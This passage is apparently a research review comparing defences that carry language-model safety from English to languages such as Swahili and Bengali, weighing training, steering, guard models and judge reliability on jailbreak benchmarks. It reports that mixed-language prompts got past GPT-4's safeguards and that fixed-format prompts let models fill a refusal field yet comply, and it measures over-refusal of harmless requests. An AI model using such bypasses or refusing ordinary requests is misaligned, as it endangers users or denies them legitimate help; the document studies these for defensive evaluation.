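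Steering had no benefit on either model and lowered Llama's MMMLU accuracy from 48% to 44%. This is surprising because strengthening the refusal direction worked so well in the PolyRefuse study. Qin and colleagues may have steered more weakly than that study did. They also count unusable text as a successful attack, and strong steering can produce a lot of it.

Xie and colleagues also tested Self-Defense and SmoothLLM, which runs several slightly scrambled copies of a prompt and combines the results. The figures are averages over English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali on MultiJail.

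| Average ASR (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.4 | 10.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 25.3 | 5.2 |
| Self-Defense | 35.1 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 12.1 | 11.0 |
| MPO | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| LoRA on shared safety neurons | 4.4 | 1.4 |

Both inference-time methods beat MPO on Gemma, but neither came close on Llama. However, the DPO and MPO figures for Llama match those that Zhao and colleagues published, so Xie and colleagues probably didn't rerun these methods. Their AdvBench-X results are even less usable, because SmoothLLM's four Llama scores are the same as on MultiJail, and Self-Defense has the same four scores on both models.

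In both studies, the best training method beat every inference-time method on average. Neither comparison includes a translate-first pipeline, a guard model or a calibrated steering method, which are the strongest alternatives to training.

### Cost, access and reversibility

| | Access needed | Target-language data | One-off cost | Running cost | Harmless requests | To undo it | If translation or language detection fails |
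|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Weights | None to full preference pairs | Data and GPU time | None | Seldom tested | Restore the old weights | Bad training data can leave lasting damage |
| Closed-form edit | Weights | Translated prompts | One calculation per layer | None | Not tested | Subtract the edit | A bad edit stays in the weights; per-language edits may load the wrong model |
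| Translate first | Messages only | None | Almost none | One or two translations per message | As in English, if the translation is right | Switch it off | Harm slips through, or the user gets a wrong answer |
| Written prompt | Messages only | None | Almost none | A few extra tokens | Varies by model | Delete it | Little changes |
| Soft prompt | Weights, which stay frozen | None to translated prompts | Short training | A few extra tokens | Some loss of answer quality | Delete it | Bad translations can spoil its training |
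| Guard model | Messages only | None to thousands of examples | None for an existing guard | A second model for every message | Few to many false alarms | Switch it off | The guard may miss harm or flag nearly everything |
| Steering | Hidden states | None to a few dozen examples | A short calculation | About 1–14% more time, depending on the method | 13% to 53% refused in low-resource languages | Switch it off | A threshold for the wrong language misses harm |

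A guard adds to the cost of every message, and training does not. A service with a million messages a day may therefore find training cheaper, while a school with a hundred users may prefer an existing guard. The school can also switch off a faulty guard within minutes. A developer who has published faulty weights can release a corrected version, but the old copies remain in use.

Closed-form edits fall between the two groups. Qin and colleagues even list Sparse Weight Editing with activation steering, because neither trains the model. The mathematics is also similar. If $x$ is a layer's input, $W$ its weights and $\Delta$ the edit, then

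$$x(W + \Delta) = xW + x\Delta$$

Adding $\Delta$ to a layer's weights has the same effect as leaving them alone and adding $x\Delta$ to the layer's output, where $x$ is the layer's input. Simple steering adds the same vector $\lambda \hat v$ for every input. Because $x\Delta$ varies with the input, a weight edit can affect harmful prompts more than harmless ones without a separate classifier.

Because the edit changes the weights, it adds no computation at inference and is part of every copy of the model. It is also quick to compute, and a developer who has kept $\Delta$ can easily remove it. But an operator can't turn it off for a single conversation.

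### When is it worth combining them?

A guard and a safety-trained model combine well if they fail on different prompts. Suppose a guard misses 7% of harmful Swahili prompts, about MrGuard's rate in untrained languages, and the model behind it answers 11% of them unsafely, as Llama does after MPO. If the failures are independent, only 0.8% of prompts get an unsafe answer. If the model answers unsafely every prompt that the guard misses, the figure is 7%. Two systems built on the same base model, both weak in Swahili, are likely to share many failures, which would put the actual rate between 0.8% and 7%.

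False alarms also add up. If a guard blocks 5% of harmless questions and the model refuses 5%, together they can reject up to 10%.

Steering and soft prompts are harder to combine with training because they depend on a particular model's hidden states. After MPO or an edit changes those states, the operator should recompute the direction and threshold. LASA avoids this problem by training the model from the start to respond to its classifier's output. Combining MPO with a closed-form edit also worked, but both of those methods change the weights.

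### A small team with a Swahili model

A small team with no Swahili safety data of its own might be about to release an open model for Swahili speakers, built on Llama-3.1-8B.

The strongest argument for changing the weights is that users of an openly released model can leave out any guard or steering code that the team recommends. The team could put a safety prompt in the model's default settings, but users can delete it, and Qwen's results show that such a prompt can backfire.

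Among the weight changes, self-distillation has the best evidence for this case. It had the lowest Swahili ASR in Qin and colleagues' comparison, without any Swahili training data or reference answers. MPO is the more cautious choice if the team wants a method that other groups have tested on this exact model. It would need machine-translated Swahili pairs, though Zhao and colleagues used only 100. A closed-form edit would make sense mainly if the team can't do even a short training run, because Sparse Weight Editing has no published Swahili results and did poorly in Bengali.

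The team can also use existing data. AfriGuard includes 960 Swahili training prompts and 982 test prompts, both harmless and harmful, with suitable answers. Grok 3 wrote them in English, Google's software translated them, and native speakers checked the translations. When Azime and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Tiny Aya Earth, on AfriGuard's prompts and answers, its F1 for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8. The team could also use the harmless prompts to measure over-refusal.

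If the team also runs a public chat service, it can add protection there. AfriGuard's small guard has about one-thirtieth as many weights as the chat model, so it would need little computation. MrGuard would be a second model as large as the chat model, and its written reasoning would delay every answer. Classifier-guided steering would add almost no computation, but on Llama it needs Swahili examples, which AfriGuard can supply. Even with those examples, the model refused only 54% of harmful prompts. Translating each message for the chat model would largely defeat the purpose of building a Swahili model, but the team could temporarily translate messages for an English safety classifier.

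Before choosing, the team should read a sample of the model's Swahili answers. Azime and colleagues found that models answering in African languages often fail to help with a harmful request only because their answers are broken or incomplete. A judge gave Llama-3.1-8B's language quality an average of 8 out of 100 across the ten African languages, compared with 74 in English. Swahili may well score above that average. But if most of the sample is unreadable, a low attack success rate is weak evidence that the model is safe, and the team should first train the model on ordinary Swahili text.

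## How far can the published results be trusted and compared?

A low ASR can come from a safe model, a lenient judge or a model that can't write a sentence in the language. This matters a great deal for MPO on Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili, where three teams got scores that cover almost the whole range. For MultiJail, the table gives the ASR, and for PKU-SafeRLHF, it gives the share of answers not rated safe.

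| Team | Test | Before training (%) | After MPO (%) | Swahili in the training data? | How unusable text counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | MultiJail | 98 | 92 | Yes | As a successful attack |
| Yang and colleagues | MultiJail | 56 | 46 | No | The judge must choose "safe" or "unsafe" |
| Bu and colleagues | MultiJail | 30.8 | 0.3 | Yes | As "invalid", so not unsafe |
| Bu and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.9 | 95.6 | Yes | Probably gets a low score, so not safe |

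The last two rows describe the same trained model. The choice of test also reverses the ranking of MPO and the distillation method SDRRL. MPO looks far better in Swahili on MultiJail, where SDRRL's ASR was 31.4%, but SDRRL did far better on PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Why the scores for one method differ

Much of the spread comes from unusable text. Let $s$, $u$ and $v$ be the shares of safe, unsafe and unusable answers, which add up to 1. Papers then report different quantities under the name ASR:

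$$\text{ASR}_{\text{strict}} = u + v, \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{lenient}} = u$$

If 5% of a model's answers are safe, 1% unsafe and 94% unusable, its ASR is 95% by the strict definition and 1% by the lenient one. Excluding the unusable answers gives 17%.

When the judge can only choose between safe and unsafe, the result depends on how it labels nonsense. Yang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to label an answer safe if it contains nothing unsafe, so garbled Swahili should count as safe. Yet they measured a higher ASR for the untrained model than Bu and colleagues did. GPT-4o may have labeled some of the nonsense unsafe because it had no "invalid" option.

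The training also differed. Yang and colleagues gave MPO no Swahili data, so their 46% doesn't show how well the method works when used as its designers intended. Bu and colleagues used 2,835 prompts instead of the original 100, took the answers from a different model, and report that they changed nothing else in MPO's setup. If they kept the batch size and the number of passes, their model went through about 40 times as many updates as the original, with settings that Zhao and colleagues had chosen for a much shorter run. That could explain why MPO made Qwen less safe in English in their experiments.

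Sample size is a smaller but still significant concern. Nearly all of the LASA paper's scores are whole percentages, which suggests that Yang and colleagues used about 100 of MultiJail's 315 prompts. If so, chance alone makes a score of 46% uncertain by about ten points either way.

Choosing the best of several runs biases the results. Yang and colleagues tried five learning rates for each method and kept the model with the best balance of safety and ability. Zhang and colleagues, who train only English safety neurons, kept the best checkpoint within each epoch. Neither team reports which prompts it used to choose. If they were the test prompts, the published scores are too good. For example, if five versions of a model all had a true ASR of 15%, the best score among them on 100 prompts would be about 11% on average, by luck. Tuning every method in the same way makes the comparison fairer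 but doesn't remove this bias from the scores.

### The same model before any training

Teams report different results even for models they haven't modified, so differences in training can't explain the disagreement. On AdvBench-X in Bengali, Zhao and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Zhang and colleagues measured 73%. With about 500 prompts, chance explains perhaps six points of that 33-point difference.

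The rule for unusable text doesn't explain the difference either. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer fulfils the prompt's malicious intent, while Zhao and colleagues also count irrelevant answers. Zhang and colleagues should therefore report the lower figure, but theirs is 33 points higher. The teams may have used different sampling settings, length limits or versions of GPT-4o.

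Four teams have tested this model on MultiJail. The last row comes from the Soteria paper.

| ASR of unmodified Llama-3.1-8B (%) | English | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Bengali minus English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 14.6 | 20.3 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 34.9 |
| Yang and colleagues | 13 | 13 | 37 | 39 | 26 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9.8 | 11.7 | 30.5 | 65.7 | 55.9 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 43 | 51 | – | 34 | −9 |

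The gap between Bengali and English ranges from 56 points to minus 9 across teams, so the teams don't agree on which language is safer. No fixed correction would reconcile their results, because Zhang and colleagues got lower figures than Zhao and colleagues in English, Chinese and Korean but a higher one in Bengali.

This makes it risky to copy a competing method's score from its paper, as Zhang and colleagues appear to have done for MPO. Their AdvBench-X table compares their own measurement of 73% ASR for untrained Llama in Bengali with the published 7% for MPO, which makes MPO appear to reduce ASR by 66 points. In the original experiment, it reduced ASR by 33 points. Their own method reached 0.6%, but nobody knows what MPO would have scored in their setup.

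Comparisons within one paper are much safer than comparisons across papers, as long as the team reran every method. Ablations, which change a single component, therefore deserve more weight than rankings of methods.

### How good are the judges?

GPT-4o judged the answers in the papers on MPO, MLC, LASA and safety-neuron training. A judge that is worse in Swahili than in English can create a safety gap or hide one. Let $p$ be the true share of unsafe answers, $c$ the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and $f$ the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

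$$\text{ASR} = c\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are unsafe in both English and Swahili, and the judge catches 90% of them in each language. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of safe answers in English and 20% in Swahili, the measured unsafe rates are 10.8% and 27%. This would show up as a gap of about 16 points, even though the model is equally safe in both languages.

In the LASA paper's manual check, GPT-4o judged Swahili answers correctly only 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried translating the answers into English before judging, but this lowered accuracy to 75%.

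Accuracy doesn't show whether the errors were missed unsafe answers or false alarms. The true ASR in the Swahili sample could have been anywhere from 20 points lower than the rate based on GPT-4o's judgments, if every error was a false alarm, to 20 points higher, if every error was a missed unsafe answer. After LASA training, Llama's measured ASR in Swahili was 8%, so false alarms could have raised it by at most eight points, but missed unsafe answers could have lowered it by more.

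Yang and colleagues don't state whether the people who checked the Swahili answers were native speakers. Neither Bu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report any human check of the judge. Native speakers checked MultiJail's prompts, but not the grading of the answers.

### Which methods have been tested for over-refusal?

The papers on MPO, MLC, LASA, Soteria and Sparse Weight Editing report no over-refusal rate in any language, and Zhang and colleagues give only a few examples in English.

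The evidence is better for the 44-language training by Neuwinger and colleagues, classifier-guided steering, and the image-and-text method by Shi and colleagues, because the results for all three include counts of harmless requests that the model refused.

The missing over-refusal rates affect the ranking of methods more than any other omission, because refusing everything in Swahili would produce a perfect ASR.

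Counting refusals can also mislead. Lemofouet and colleagues cite IndicJR, a study of 12 South Asian languages, in which prompts requiring answers in a fixed JSON format produced more refusals but didn't prevent harmful answers. A model can apparently fill in the refusal field and comply anyway.

### Translated prompts and local ones

Nearly all the tests of these methods use prompts translated from English. The examples in Yang and colleagues' LASA paper include a Swahili request to write that the attacks of 11 September were a hoax, and a Bengali request for a provocative article claiming that immigrants in the United States pay almost no taxes. These are reasonable tests of whether a refusal carries over between languages, but they probably don't reflect what worries people in Dar es Salaam or Dhaka.

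Zhang and colleagues defend using translated prompts because native prompts would differ from the English ones in content, context and length as well as language, so a difference in safety could have several causes. This is a good argument for using translations to measure the multilingual safety gap, which compares the same requests across languages. But it doesn't show that translations are a good measure of how safe a model is for a language's speakers.

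GPT-OSS-20B did very well on translated HarmBench prompts, but in a study that Lemofouet and colleagues cite, it recommended toxic local products as safe in Hausa. A user who asks about such a product has no harmful intent for the model to detect, and needs accurate information rather than a refusal. It isn't clear that any of the methods that transfer refusals from English would help.

Lemofouet and colleagues cite another study, which found that requests combining several kinds of harm often change meaning in translation. They also cite the makers of LionGuard 2, a moderation classifier for Singapore, who found that naively translated training data made their classifier worse.

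Better tests exist, such as LinguaSafe, which mixes translated, culturally adapted and natively written prompts in 12 languages, including Bengali and Malay, and SEA-SafeguardBench, which covers risks specific to Southeast Asia. There are fewer for African languages. The localised prompts discussed above, which cover four of these languages, were used to study hidden states, not to compare training methods.

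Real users also mix languages. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that this is normal conversation in much of Africa, not an attack. In one study in the review, mixed-language prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards 40% of the time.

### Does an English anchor export English norms?

If a method trains a model to refuse in Hausa whatever it refuses in English, Hausa speakers get rules that someone else chose. Zhang and colleagues warn that their own method could enforce "anglocentric safety norms" on other cultures.

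Zhao and colleagues cite the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta to support their claim that safety rules are universal. They say they don't want to impose any culture's standards, and leave the harder problem of differing cultural values to future work. Zhang and colleagues make a narrower argument about what they call fundamental safety, which covers topics such as making weapons, self-harm and extreme violence, where cultures largely agree.

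The narrower version is better. A company's usage policy binds its customers in every country, but that doesn't show that the customers would have chosen it. The training and test data also go well beyond weapons and violence. In their instructions to the judge, Bu and colleagues list 14 concerns, including adult content and "controversial topics, politics", and call for responses that show "globally acceptable values". Which political topics are controversial depends a good deal on the country.

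An English anchor can leave out harms that English data don't cover, such as the products in Hausa, but developers can fix this by adding local data. It can also make the model refuse things that are legal and ordinary where the user lives. More data of the usual kind would make that problem worse, so someone has to decide which refusals to transfer.

Results broken down by type of harm would make that decision easier. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) introduces M-ALERT, a test that sorts its prompts into 32 categories so that an operator can judge a model by local law and policy. For example, cannabis, which is legal in some countries and a crime in others, has its own category. Most models in the study gave many answers about it that the judge rated unsafe, but an operator in a country where cannabis is legal could reasonably ignore those results.

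### English is not always the safest language

M-ALERT has about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages: English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. Friedrich and colleagues had several systems translate each English prompt, kept the version that an automatic quality measure rated highest, and discarded prompts with no good translation. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. These are the overall results for five of the models:

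| Safe answers (%) | English | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.8 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 96.8 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-Small | 93.5 | 95.7 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.6 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| Aya-23-8B | 68.8 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 63.4 |

English is the safest language for two of these models and the least safe for two others. It ranks first for safety in Llama-3-8B and last in Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size from the same developer.

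Propaganda requests account for much of Llama-3.1-8B's lower safety score in English. The model answered them safely 55% of the time in English and between 93% and 98% in the other languages. The overall scores match a plain average over the 32 categories, so without propaganda the English score would be 98.6%. That is still the lowest of the five languages, but only 0.3 points behind Italian instead of 1.6. Llama Guard, the judge, may also be stricter about propaganda in English, since its performance could vary by language.

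All five languages have plenty of training text, so this doesn't cast doubt on the much larger gaps in Bengali or Swahili. But MPO copies weak English preferences as well as strong ones, so training Spanish to match English could make Llama less safe in Spanish on prompts asking for propaganda. Before training, a developer should measure the anchor language's safety in each category, and use a different language or a fixed target where English does badly.

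### The models are small and getting old

The experiments on MPO, MLC, LASA and Sparse Weight Editing used models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, mostly released in 2024 and 2025. Only the LASA experiments included models above 9 billion. Zhao and colleagues list the lack of larger models as a limitation and attribute it to their computing budget.

Model size may affect the results. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiments, the mix of training languages that worked best on a model with 70 billion weights did worst on one with 8 billion. Bu and colleagues found that English-only DPO evened out safety across languages less on bigger models. Before training, the ten languages' safe rates had a standard deviation of about 35 points on both the 1.5-billion and the 7-billion version of Qwen2.5. DPO reduced it by five points on the smaller model and one point on the larger. Bu and colleagues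 suggest that small models have to share their internal representations across languages, while larger ones have room for separate ones. If this trend continued, large models would have less of the sharing that some methods rely on. But the trend comes from only three sizes of one model, and adding MLC worked well on all three.

LASA's results are more encouraging, since the attack success rate stayed about as low on the larger models as on the smaller ones. Friedrich and colleagues also found that a model's safety had less to do with its size than with whether it had been trained to follow instructions.

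Reasoning may matter more than model size. Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but Yang and colleagues switched this off when they tested the Qwen3 models. MLC acts most directly on the first word of the output, so it may have much less effect on whether the model refuses if a thousand words of reasoning come first. On the other hand, a model that reasons in English about a Swahili request might apply its English safety training even without MLC.

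### What a fair comparison would measure

- The shares of safe, unsafe and unusable answers, reported separately for each language.
- The unmodified model and every competing method, rerun with the same prompts, settings and judge, and tuned on prompts that aren't in the test.
- Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, written in each target language.
- The share of answers in the language of the prompt.
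- The judge's rates of missed harm and false alarms in each language, checked by native speakers on answers from before and after training.
- Locally written prompts alongside translated ones, with results by type of harm.
- At least one large, recent model, with its reasoning switched on.
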